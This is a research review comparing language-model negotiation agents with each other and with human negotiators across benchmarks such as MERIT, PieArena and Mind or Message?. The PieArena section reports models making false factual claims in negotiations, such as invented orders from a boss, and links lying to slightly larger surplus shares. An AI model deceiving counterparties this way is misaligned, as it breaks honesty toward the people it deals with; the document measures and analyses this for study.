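Consumer surplus (*CS*) is the buyer's share of the gap between the most it would pay and the seller's cost. Negotiation power (*NP*) measures how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's opening offer towards the seller's cost. Acquisition ratio (*AR*) measures how similar the item bought is to the item wanted, based on a language model's numerical representation of each.

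Suppose a seller whose camera cost $350 opens at $550, and a buyer who would pay up to $500 gets it for $450. *CS* is 50/150, or 0.33, and *NP* is 100/200, or 0.5. *AR* is 1 because the buyer got the camera it wanted. The score is about 1.88 out of 3.

MERIT matched people's choices better than profit did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MERIT scored 0.80 and profit scored 0.68. People evidently cared about more than price, such as whether the buyer got the right product.

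However, the formula gives a lot of credit for buying any suitable item. If the buyer paid its full $500 for the camera, it would gain nothing from the deal and still score about 1.33. Failed talks seem to count as zero in the published averages. Training on this score would therefore strongly reward a model for closing deals, and the two Qwen models did close deals when their reward favoured that over walking away.

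Oh and colleagues put MERIT into the buyer's prompt as feedback and compared this with a prompt that only asked the model to reason before acting. Six buyers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, bargained with a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. With MERIT, their average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75 when one product was on offer and from 1.54 to 1.79 when there were several. The feedback also changed how models reasoned. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to feign disinterest. With MERIT, it estimated the seller's cost from the seller's concessions and worked out what a price of $450 would score. An agent can't use the MERIT formula without guessing the seller's cost, which may be why Gemini appeared to model its partner.

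A third method, which raises the buyer's offers on a fixed schedule from 50% of its budget to 100%, shows how much a combined score can hide. With one product, the schedule averaged only 1.00 because it reached a deal in 36.2% of negotiations, compared with 96.6% for the MERIT prompt. Dividing each average by its deal rate gives about 2.75 per completed deal for the schedule and 1.81 for MERIT. The schedule may have closed mainly with sellers who had room to lower their prices, so it might not get such good terms from others. Still, a buyer who can easily shop elsewhere might prefer it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the schedule scored higher than MERIT even with failed negotiations included.

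The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on negotiations that people had preferred. These negotiations were between language models, so the model learned from people's judgments, not from how people bargain. When several products were on offer, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65.3% to 93.1%. Its score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57, so most of the improvement came from closing deals more often. With a single product, its score hardly changed. Although the training used only one type of market, it carried over to tests that covered all nine types with an unfamiliar seller.

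Unsurprisingly, a model scores higher on a formula after seeing it, so Oh and colleagues asked another language model, Gemma 3 27B, to compare the negotiations. It usually favoured the ones that used MERIT. A new comparison by people would have been better evidence that people prefer the result.

AgoraBench also tests anchoring more cleanly than the two NegotiationArena studies, because the experimenters set the opening price. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $444.60 for a camera when the seller opened at $550, and $432.10 when the seller opened at $520. Two other Gemini models also paid less after the lower opening. When the buyer named the first price, two of the three models paid less, while Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but changing the opening price or the first speaker will probably change the scores.

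### Changing only what each side knows

In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues kept the models, markets and rules the same and varied what each agent knew about the others. At the lowest level, agents know only their own values. With coarse information, they also learn, for example, how the other side ranks the goods or whether any price would suit both. With full information, they see everyone's exact values. The researchers tested ten models this way, mostly against copies of themselves.

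One of the games is an auction with three buyers and three sellers, who each trade at most one unit and can't talk. Every buyer submits a bid and every seller an asking price. A program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. In that order, each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, until a bid is lower than the asking price it is paired with. The table shows the percentage of the available gains that some of the models achieved.

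| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Full information lowered the gains for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also changed their ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with coarse information but 28 points behind with full information.

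This is probably because agents ask for more when they can see how much there is to take. Suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and the seller's cost is $30. If the buyer bids $75 and the seller asks for $45, they trade at $60. If each sees the other's figure and tries to claim most of the $60 surplus, the buyer might bid $45 while the seller asks for $75, so they don't trade and both get nothing. In the experiment, full information led every model to ask for more above its cost when selling, and all but one to bid further below its value when buying. The program still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, since they would have achieved more than 99% of the available gains if all the profitable pairs had traded.

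When agents could talk and make counteroffers, the effect of full information depended on the model. In a game where two agents swapped goods, full information lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced the total. In markets where the second agent had more room to make such counteroffers, that agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and the other agent's fell by 22.5.

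These results came from swaps of two goods. With ten goods, good trades were harder to find, and full information raised total gains for nine of the ten models. It also mattered who received the information. Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact values to a mediator, which tried to maximise total gains by proposing a trade that both agents could accept or refuse. The four models they tested came close to the maximum, though part of the improvement may be due to the mediator's different goal and rules.

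In bargaining over a single price, the researchers used a score that rewards both reaching a deal and sharing it evenly:

*W* = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

The balance score measures how evenly the price splits the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split 0.36, and failed talks 0. With a limit of four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 70% to 93.3% but lowered its average balance score in completed deals from 0.84 to 0.24. Compared with hiding the exact values, full information would therefore look better on deal rate and worse on balance.

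Much of the imbalance came from which agent went first. With two messages, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or refuse it, as in the ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 sellers with full information took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. More messages made the split fairer for most models. With six messages, full information gave better overall scores than coarse information for seven of the ten models, but not for GPT-5.1 or Grok 4.7.

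Self-play didn't always predict how different models would do against each other. In auctions against copies of itself, Gemini 3.7 Flash did better with full information. But all six mixed pairings tested, including those with Gemini 3.7 Flash, did worse in auctions with full information, losing between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points.

The trading game's instructions probably contributed to these results, because they told agents to maximise their own gain and not to accept an offer just because it was profitable. The researchers also set reasoning effort to low, while Zhang and colleagues used the highest setting where they could, so the two studies may show different behaviour from the same models. The error estimates cover differences between markets but not how much a model's answers would vary if it played the same market again.

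The safeguards in the price game also hid attempts to accept a loss from the scores. In one negotiation with coarse information, a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer that valued an item at $41.40 accepted a price of $55, although it had just concluded in its private reasoning that it should refuse. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss in 13 of 180 negotiations with limited information. The software blocked all 13 deals and gave both sides zero, so they scored the same as ordinary failures to agree.

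## How do models compare with human negotiators?

A model can beat every other model in a tournament and still bargain worse than a person. For *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiations involving business-school students and more than 25,000 between language models. Pairs of GPT-5 agents found better deals than pairs of students. When GPT-5 and students bargained with each other, GPT-5 took more of the surplus in a price negotiation but not in a job negotiation with several terms. Two other studies, which used smaller or older models, had results less favourable to the models.

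### The PieArena scenarios

The researchers adapted six scenarios from MBA negotiation courses.

| Scenario | What the parties negotiate | Who played it |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several terms | Student pairs; each model with a copy of itself |
| Hire Talent | A job offer with seven terms | Students against GPT-5; models against each other |
| IP License | An upfront fee and a bonus for an invention | Models against each other |
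| Service Quote | A contractor's price | Models against each other |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students against GPT-5 |
| Site Purchase | A sale with no acceptable deal | Each model with a copy of itself |

In each scenario, two negotiators exchange free text for up to six rounds. Each sees only its own payoffs and walk-away value. To close a deal, one side submits the terms in a fixed format and the other confirms them. If they don't close a deal, each gets its walk-away value.

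In the licensing scenario, joint surplus can come from an unusual source, the two sides' disagreement about whether a regulator will approve the invention. The firm pays the bonus only if the regulator approves, and the inventor is much more confident of approval than the firm. If the inventor puts the chance at 60% and the firm at 10%, a $10 million bonus is worth $6 million to the inventor in expectation and costs the firm only $1 million, so both expect to gain by moving money from the upfront fee to the bonus.

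Site Purchase tests whether a model can walk away from a negotiation. The buyer wants complete freedom to use the site, and the seller will sell only if its current use continues, so the right move is to leave without a deal. But their price limits overlap, so an agent that considers only price will find room for one.

Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models, of which 232 ran reliably. In Site Purchase, 149 of those walked away in all six test runs, and the other 83 made a deal at least once. Only 20 of the 149 then completed SnyderMed correctly six times in a row. The researchers dropped some of these for practical reasons, removed near-duplicates and added newly released models, ending with 13.

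The researchers used SnyderMed both to screen the models and to compare them with student pairs. This affects the comparison because they had already excluded models that couldn't finish the scenario, but had not screened the students in this way.

### A ranking based on surplus share

To rank the 13 models, the researchers had each one play every other in both roles. A record of wins and losses would treat a 51% share of the surplus the same as a 95% share, so they built a statistical model that predicts the share itself:

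*E*[*y*] = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−η)), where η = (θ₁ − θ₂) + γ*x* + φ

Here *y* is the surplus share of the agent in the first role, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' skills. The value of *x* is 1 if the agent in the first role speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, so γ measures the effect of speaking first. The last term, φ, measures how much the scenario favours the first role. The researchers choose the values that best fit all the results, and they allow shares to vary more in some scenarios than in others. On results not used in the fitting, the method had a mean squared error of 0.033, compared with 0.045 for an Elo rating like the one used in chess.

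In Service Quote, for example, GPT-5 had a skill of 0.46 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had −0.44. If role and speaking order made no difference, GPT-5 could expect about 71% of the surplus against Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the role effect, φ, was 0.48 in this scenario, so GPT-5 could expect about 80% in the better role and about 61% in the worse one. Two equally skilled agents would split the surplus roughly 62 to 38 because of their roles alone. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage. If the agents would otherwise split the surplus evenly, the first speaker would get 46% of it.

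GPT-5 ranked first overall and first on price. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked eleventh on price and first in the two scenarios with several issues, though the top few models in those scenarios were too close to separate with confidence. The ranking uses each agent's share of the surplus the pair created, so an agent can rank well by taking most of the surplus from a poor deal.

### Student pairs and model pairs

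Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated SnyderMed and reached an average efficiency of 87.4%. Each model then played a copy of itself 20 times. The models' published averages cover only completed deals, so the last column gives recalculated averages that count failed talks as zero.

| Negotiators | Deals in 20 games | Efficiency in deals | Efficiency with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 96.0% | 91.2% |
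| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Grok 4 | 18 | 94.3% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 92.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 82.2% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 75.4% | 75.4% |

In completed deals, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models, including both Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did significantly worse. The other four, including GPT-5.2, did not differ significantly from the students. Grok 4's advantage depends on leaving out its two failed negotiations.

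These scores don't show how well a model would do against a different opponent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest efficiency of all 13 models in these games but ranked fourth overall on surplus share when it played other models. GPT-5's 96% comes from games in which both sides reasoned in much the same way. A person and GPT-5 might find it harder to work out which trades would help them both.

### Students against GPT-5

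In Main Street, students negotiated to sell a property to GPT-5 and closed a deal in 82 of 89 sessions. The main analysis uses 68 of those deals, and the students spoke first in half of them. GPT-5 took about $120,600 of the $200,000 surplus (60.3%), and the students took about $79,400. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-5's lead over the students may not reflect a difference in skill, because the students were always the sellers. In Service Quote, the other price scenario, the better role was worth about as much as that lead. The buyer in Main Street may not have had such an advantage, and the seller may even have had the better role. Games with the roles reversed, or between two students, would have shown how much of the lead came from being the buyer.

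Hire Talent avoids this problem because students played both recruiters and candidates. They closed 51 deals in 55 sessions, and in the 40 deals that the researchers analysed, students took 53.8% of the surplus. The 95% confidence interval is 44.5% to 62.9%, so the result is consistent with a small lead for either side. The researchers calculate that the data are about three times as likely if students and GPT-5 were equally good as if one was systematically better, which is at most moderate evidence of equal skill.

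Both sides had help in Hire Talent. The students had finished a semester-long negotiation course and had just been coached on trading one issue for another. GPT-5 had software that tracked the negotiation and planned its next move. With the same software, GPT-5 had the highest estimated skill of the 13 models in this scenario, so the students did about as well as one of the strongest opponents available.

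### What the extra software did

Before each message, one module summarised the offers so far and listed the other side's likely priorities, marking which ones were guesses. A second module set a goal and suggested tactics. Its instructions recommended conceding things that matter little to the agent but a lot to the other side, in return for things the agent values more. Negotiation courses teach much the same thing, so some of the improvement may have come from this advice.

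Six models were significantly more efficient in SnyderMed with both modules than without them, and no model remained significantly less efficient than the students. In a test of 12 of the models, the tracking module alone produced significant gains for three, and the two modules together produced significant gains for six.

However, these averages also leave out failed talks. With the modules, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average in completed deals rose from 75.4% to 86.0%, but it completed only 12 of 20 negotiations, down from 20. If failed talks count as zero, its average fell from about 75% to 52% and Grok 3's fell from about 81% to 72%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 76% to 90%. The modules helped one model find better deals, but they seem to have made it harder for another to reach any deal.

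### Lies, reputation and arithmetic

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the agents lied, which the payoffs don't show. They had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside the agents' private instructions and count false factual claims, such as an invented order from a boss. Across the three scenarios that models played against each other, the lie rate (false claims per message) was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% for Grok 4.

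Claude Sonnet 4.5, like o4-mini-high, lied more in games about price alone (50.4%) than in games with several issues (23.3%). Gemini 3 Pro lied more in games with several issues (47.9%, compared with 24.0% on price alone). The modules raised GPT-4.1's lying rate from 32.9% to 45.7% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 26.8% to 19.1%.

In 3,270 deals with several issues, the agent that lied more tended to take slightly more of the surplus. A typical difference in lie rates (one standard deviation) was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points. A second judge, GPT-5.2, rated how suitable each agent seemed for repeat business. A typical advantage in that rating was associated with 1.8 percentage points less of the surplus.

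These figures don't establish that lying leads to better results. The analysis covers only completed deals, so it leaves out any negotiation that failed partly because of a lie. An agent may also have received a lower reputation score for bargaining hard rather than for lying. The success of "warmer" agents in the competition that MIT Sloan describes also suggests that an agent can have a good reputation without getting worse results.

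The lie counts are also uncertain. Eight language-model judges agreed only loosely (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The GPT-5 judge's counts correlated at 0.76 with the average of two human annotators, whose counts correlated at 0.64 with each other. All the lie rates come from games between models, so they don't show whether the students were more honest than the models.

Some models that negotiated well were bad at arithmetic. At the end of a multi-issue game, each agent reported what the deal was worth to it. GPT-5.2 was always right, while Grok 3 was right 15.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 5.4%. Yet Grok 3 took about half the surplus in these games, and across all the models, accuracy had no clear association with surplus share.

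### People met in the middle, models didn't

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLM Rationalis?*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, that language models lack human-like negotiation strategies and that better models don't negotiate better. They used a house sale with an asking price of $240,000, in which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. They had each of four OpenAI models play itself 100 times and compared the results with human results from a 2023 study.

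People settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint of the zone of possible agreement. The models' medians were $225,000 for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano. These medians changed little when the two sides could exchange only numbers.

To describe how offers changed, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

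The offer *y* at turn *x* follows an S-shaped curve, with concessions that are slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The total change in the offer depends on *b*, its pace on *a* and its timing on *c*. The researchers call *d*, the offer at the middle of the curve, the anchor. The anchor was $225,000 for every model's buyer and about $230,000 for human buyers.

The human figure doesn't mean that people opened in the middle, because the anchor isn't the opening offer. The researchers also calculate a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. It is high when a negotiator makes most of its concessions in a short burst. Human buyers scored 0.64, while model buyers scored between 0.01 and 0.39. The models were rigid about the price they aimed for, but people scored as more rigid in how they conceded.

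The instructions may largely explain why the models stuck to $225,000. The buyer instructions that Shah and colleagues publish, which come from a later part of the study, include the line "Your target price is $225,000". A buyer that keeps offering that amount is following its instructions, and may still have worked out what the seller would accept.

The study's tests of bargaining power are better evidence of a weakness. The researchers told one side either that it had attractive alternatives and plenty of time, or that it had poor alternatives and urgently needed to settle. With details about the house included, GPT-4.1 mini reached a median of $232,500 whether the seller's bargaining position was strong or weak, and GPT-4o mini reached $225,000 in all six combinations tested. A seller who could wait should usually get more than one who had to sell. However, the study has no human results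 for these combinations, so it can't show that people would have adapted better.

The claim that more capable models don't negotiate better has less support, because it rests on four fairly small models from one company, playing against copies of themselves. In August 2026, Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 supply-contract negotiations and concluded that "capability governs value creation". *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also found that more capable models reached higher joint efficiency. Neither study compared models with people, but both covered a much wider range of ability.

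### Similar totals from different trades

The third comparison involves no conversation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Crystal Qian and colleagues had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players take turns proposing a trade, three times each, and the other two privately accept or refuse. If both accept, the program randomly picks one of them to make the trade.

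Suppose a green chip is worth $0.50 to each of two players, and a blue chip is worth $0.20 to the first and $0.90 to the second. If the first player trades five blue chips for five of the second player's green ones, the first gains $1.50 and the second gains $2.00.

The researchers recruited 216 people online to play for real money. They gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian program keeps a list of the values each opponent might place on the chips and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. If an opponent refuses to give five green chips for five red ones, for example, the program rules out every value of red above $0.50 for that opponent.

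The table shows how much of the largest available surplus each group gained.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between GPT-4o and people were not statistically significant, but the two traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it requested, and other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. It sometimes used up chips this way that it needed for a better trade later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but still gained the most.

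No group included both people and programs. GPT-4o's generosity did not lower the group's total when another GPT-4o agent received the extra chips, but it might have left GPT-4o with very little against a Bayesian agent or a selfish person. A tester who saw only the group totals would miss this risk.

The Bayesian agents' lead shows that human performance is a modest standard in this game, even if the game's fixed values and single-shot play exaggerated that lead. Purpose-built programs also did well in the freight tournament run by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, but Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, earned the highest average profit of any shipper.

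### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models explains much of the difference between the studies' results. OpenAI's o4-mini appears in all three and did poorly each time. In *PieArena*, with reasoning effort set to high, it reached only 78.0% efficiency in SnyderMed, significantly less than the students. In the house sale it settled close to the seller's minimum, and in the chip game it couldn't reliably propose valid trades. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same trouble in the chip game and was the least efficient model in *PieArena*. These results are consistent with GPT-5 doing as well as students or better. If Shah and colleagues had tested GPT-5, they might have reached a different conclusion about better models.

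The studies also define success differently. In the house sale, any price between $225,000 and $235,000 is fully efficient, and a model that plays both sides gains on one side exactly what it loses on the other, so the study can only measure whether the model behaves like a person. A buyer that took 60% of the surplus would look successful in Main Street, but in the house sale, Shah and colleagues would count it as further from the human result than a buyer that took 50%. Chip trading and job offers allow joint gains, so a pair can do better than people without either side taking advantage of the other.

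Finally, the human groups differ. *PieArena*'s students had just completed a negotiation course, while the chip traders were strangers recruited online who weren't required to know how to negotiate. Even setting aside the differences between the games, it is a smaller achievement for GPT-4o to match the chip traders than for GPT-5 to match the students.

### How far the student comparison goes

Trained students are a reasonable standard for a short exercise. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which professionals did not significantly outperform students with some negotiation training. The two groups may still have differed, and a professional who knows an industry could have an advantage that can't be used in a classroom case. The students in the comparison also came from one university. Those who played GPT-5 had knowingly chosen to negotiate with a chatbot, which may have changed how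 hard they bargained or how much they trusted its claims.

The evidence is enough to conclude that GPT-5 could compete with trained students in short written negotiations with fixed payoffs. The evidence that it was better than them is weaker, because its clearest win came in a game where it always had the same role. The results also provide little evidence about language models in general, because six of the 13 models did worse than the students when run without the extra modules, even though screening had already removed most of the original candidates.

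As of December 2026, research on models newer than GPT-5 has mostly left out human negotiators. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 bargain with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Sol with a copy of itself, but included no human players. Liang and Xu compared models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with a theoretical equilibrium. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to the company's Project Deal, compared models that traded books on behalf of its employees, but had no baseline in which employees negotiated for themselves.

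*Choose Your Agent* (2026) studies people who bargain with an AI's help. Players in the chip game can use a language model as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that trades for them. The study uses the earlier human groups, who gained about 54% of the available surplus, as its baseline. It reports an advantage for delegates and examines whether people lose some of the benefit by changing or rejecting an adviser's proposals.

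Newer models may well do better than GPT-5 against students, but later models don't always negotiate better. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, yet it had lower average efficiency in SnyderMed and ranked below GPT-5 on surplus share.

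## Does a good deal show that the model understood the other side?

The candidate in the job example could reach the best joint deal just by working down its own list until the employer agreed. The employer could also work out that deal and propose it, leaving the candidate only to accept. Either way, the score would be the same as if the candidate had understood what the employer wanted.

An agent can get a good deal without understanding the other side. The rule-based program did well in the scoreable games, and GPT-4o agents could do well in the chip game by accepting generous offers. To find out what an agent understood, researchers have to measure its model of its partner separately from its deals.

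### 160 negotiations and 2,880 probes

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It generated 40 scenarios about job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues and five possible terms per issue. Each side has a private payoff table that adds up to 100 points. Two issues each matter much more to one side than to the other, so the sides can trade them. On the third, the sides want opposite terms, and the fourth hardly matters to either side. On the fifth, the compatible issue, both sides want the same term. A scenario has only 3,125 possible deals, so a program can check them all and find the exact Pareto frontier.

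Two families of models played each scenario four times. They swapped roles, and they were told to describe their priorities truthfully in some games and allowed to misrepresent them in others. On each turn, an agent sent a message, proposed a complete deal and decided whether to accept the current offer.

The researchers then froze the 160 transcripts. A model read each one from each side's position and reported the other side's top priority, its ranking of the issues, its walk-away value and any issue on which the two sides agreed. It did this under nine conditions, which makes 2,880 probes. The conditions changed one thing at a time:

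- whether the reader was the negotiator or an outsider with a stake in similar deals
- whether the outsider's payoff table matched the other side's or opposed it
- whether the other side's messages sounded assertive or accommodating, with the same offers
- whether a label described the other side as senior or junior
- whether the probe asked about the other side's wishes or about its beliefs

Li and colleagues say only that two model families negotiated and that a single model answered all the probes. They don't name any of the models, so it is unclear whether the results describe the best models of 2026 or much weaker ones.

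### Deals hardly better than random ones

The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. For comparison, the researchers calculated the results of picking at random from all the deals both sides would accept.

| | Agents | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals on the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Deals with the best term on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |
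| Available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

The first row looks the worst, but it is the least informative because it counts a deal just off the frontier the same as a terrible one. Also, 0.7% of 154 deals is about one deal, and random choice would have produced one or two. The last row is more informative, and it shows that the agents did better than chance but avoided only about 15% of the loss from a random deal. Dishonesty doesn't explain the shortfall, because the loss was 19.5% with truthful agents and 21.6% with agents that were allowed to mislead, a difference that could be due to chance.

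The agents missed the best term on the compatible issue in 76.6% of their deals. Both sides have the same favourite term on this issue, so two agents that each insisted on their own favourite would agree on it immediately. Whenever they missed it, the agent that proposed the final deal had given up points on that issue and lowered the other side's score too, which is good evidence that it didn't know what its partner wanted. Getting the term right would be poor evidence that the agent did know, because it could do so just by insisting on its own favourite.

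### The same transcript with a different payoff table

The probes show how much a reader could learn about the other side from the conversation. Random guessing would identify the top priority 20% of the time.

| Condition | Correct about the other side's top priority |
|---|---|
| Reader as negotiator | 51.2% |
| Reader as outsider | 53.8% |
| Outsider whose table matches the other side's | 66.6% |
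| Outsider whose table opposes the other side's | 51.6% |
| Assertive messages | 52.5% |
| Accommodating messages | 47.2% |
| "Senior" label | 52.8% |
| "Junior" label | 52.8% |

The reader did much better than guessing but was still wrong about half the time. As the negotiator, it identified the compatible issue in 36.9% of cases. Its estimate of the other side's walk-away value was off by 22.9 points on average, when the true value was 30% of the most that side could get. It was almost as confident when it was wrong (0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1) as when it was right (0.537).

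Changing the reader's own payoff table had the largest effect. Suppose an employer's messages mention both pay and the start date without making clear which matters more. A reader whose payoff table favors pay says that pay is the employer's priority, while one whose table favors the start date says it is the start date. The messages are the same, so the readers must be attributing their own preferences to the employer, which psychologists call projection. In the experiment, accuracy was 15 points higher when the reader's table matched the other side's, because projection then gives the right answer without any inference. Changing the tone affected accuracy by about a third as much, and the seniority label had no effect.

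The reader wasn't only projecting, or it would have been right every time with the matching table and almost never with the opposing one. Some projection may even be sensible. People who negotiate similar deals often want similar things, so a reader with little other information could treat its own wishes as weak evidence of the other side's. In these scenarios, projection was a poor guide to the other side's priorities because the researchers always gave the two sides different top priorities. This also matters for test design, because the same model will seem to understand its partners better in a test where both sides happen to want similar things.

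The belief probe asked an agent what the other side thought the agent's top priority was. The answer matched the other side's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation much better than they infer the other side's mental state. However, the same model gave both answers after reading the same transcript, so part of the match may reflect the model's own consistency.

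Using a single reader creates a wider problem. The model that answered as "the negotiator" had not necessarily negotiated, and it had no memory of the talks beyond the transcript, so it is unsurprising that outsiders did as well as negotiators. The probes measure what one model could infer from a finished conversation, which may differ from what the agents believed while they were bargaining. The researchers acknowledge that even an agent's report of its own beliefs may not describe what determined its offers. However, the projection effect appeared regardless of which model family played which role, ranging from 13.8 to 17.5 points.

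The study's most direct evidence on whether good deals show understanding comes from splitting the negotiations into halves by how accurate the reader's partner models were. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the available value and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. The halves differed more on the compatible issue, where 26.7% of deals in the more accurate half had the best term, compared with 18.8% in the other. So a deal's efficiency alone was almost no guide to how well the reader understood the parties. This is only an association in 154 invented deals, and it can't show what would happen if an agent knew more about its partner before the talks began.

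### People overlook shared interests too

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of human negotiators failed to notice when their interests were completely compatible, and so settled for worse deals. This error, known as the incompatibility bias, was unrelated to another common one, the belief that whatever one side gains the other must lose. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that these lose-lose agreements were pervasive.

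Missing a compatible issue is therefore not evidence of a defect specific to language models, though models and people may miss it for different reasons. The agents in *Mind or Message?* did about as well on that issue as random choice, which could be because they assumed a conflict or because they paid no attention to the issue.

Studies of human negotiators suggest that understanding the other side's interests helps people, but that they don't always use what they understand. In Thompson and Hastie's experiments, people who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than people who learned about them late. But Thompson and Hrebec point out that people sometimes accept the worse deal even when they know their interests are compatible with the other side's.

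### Telling the agent what its partner wants

Researchers can test the same link in models by giving an agent information about the other side and seeing whether its deals improve. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. In some conditions, one or both got a ranked list of the other's priorities. The table gives each side's average score, where 0 is as bad as no deal and 1 is that side's ideal deal.

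| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average score and slightly lowered the seller's, though the seller's drop could be due to chance. These averages seem to cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, the information lowered the seller's average from about 0.39 to 0.31 and left the buyer's at about 0.56, so it helped neither of them. The rise in failed talks may be partly luck, because each condition had only 100 negotiations and the failure rate was 13% in one experiment and 5% in another under what seem to be the same conditions.

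The agents' written reasoning often named the other side's priorities correctly before the middle of the talks, as one would expect when the prompt included them. But when making offers, sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost the same price as those who hadn't, within $1,000 on average. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much either side cared about price.

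Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents state, before every offer, one thing they would give up and one thing they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, this brought their deals no closer to the Pareto frontier, and the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%. The tracking and planning modules in *PieArena* made several models more efficient, so software can help, but making agents state one trade at a time does not seem to be enough.

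Giving both sides the lists brought deals closer to the frontier and slightly raised the buyer's and seller's combined score. But a measure of joint efficiency would reward an agent that uses what it knows to please the other side, even though that agent represents its own side poorly.

Other models may use such knowledge better. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), where only a price is at stake, Claude Opus 4.7 played almost perfectly once it knew its opponent's hidden traits. Some of the difference may be due to the easier task, since an agent that knows its opponent's price limit knows more or less what to offer, while an agent that knows its opponent's priorities still has to work out which trades to make.

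### Reading other people's negotiations

In 2024, Kwon and colleagues tested understanding separately from bargaining by asking models questions about negotiations between people. They built 35 tasks from four collections of dialogues, including *Deal or No Deal?*, in which people divide items such as hats and balls, and *CaSiNo*, in which they negotiate as campsite neighbours. The model took the position of one negotiator and saw only what that person knew.

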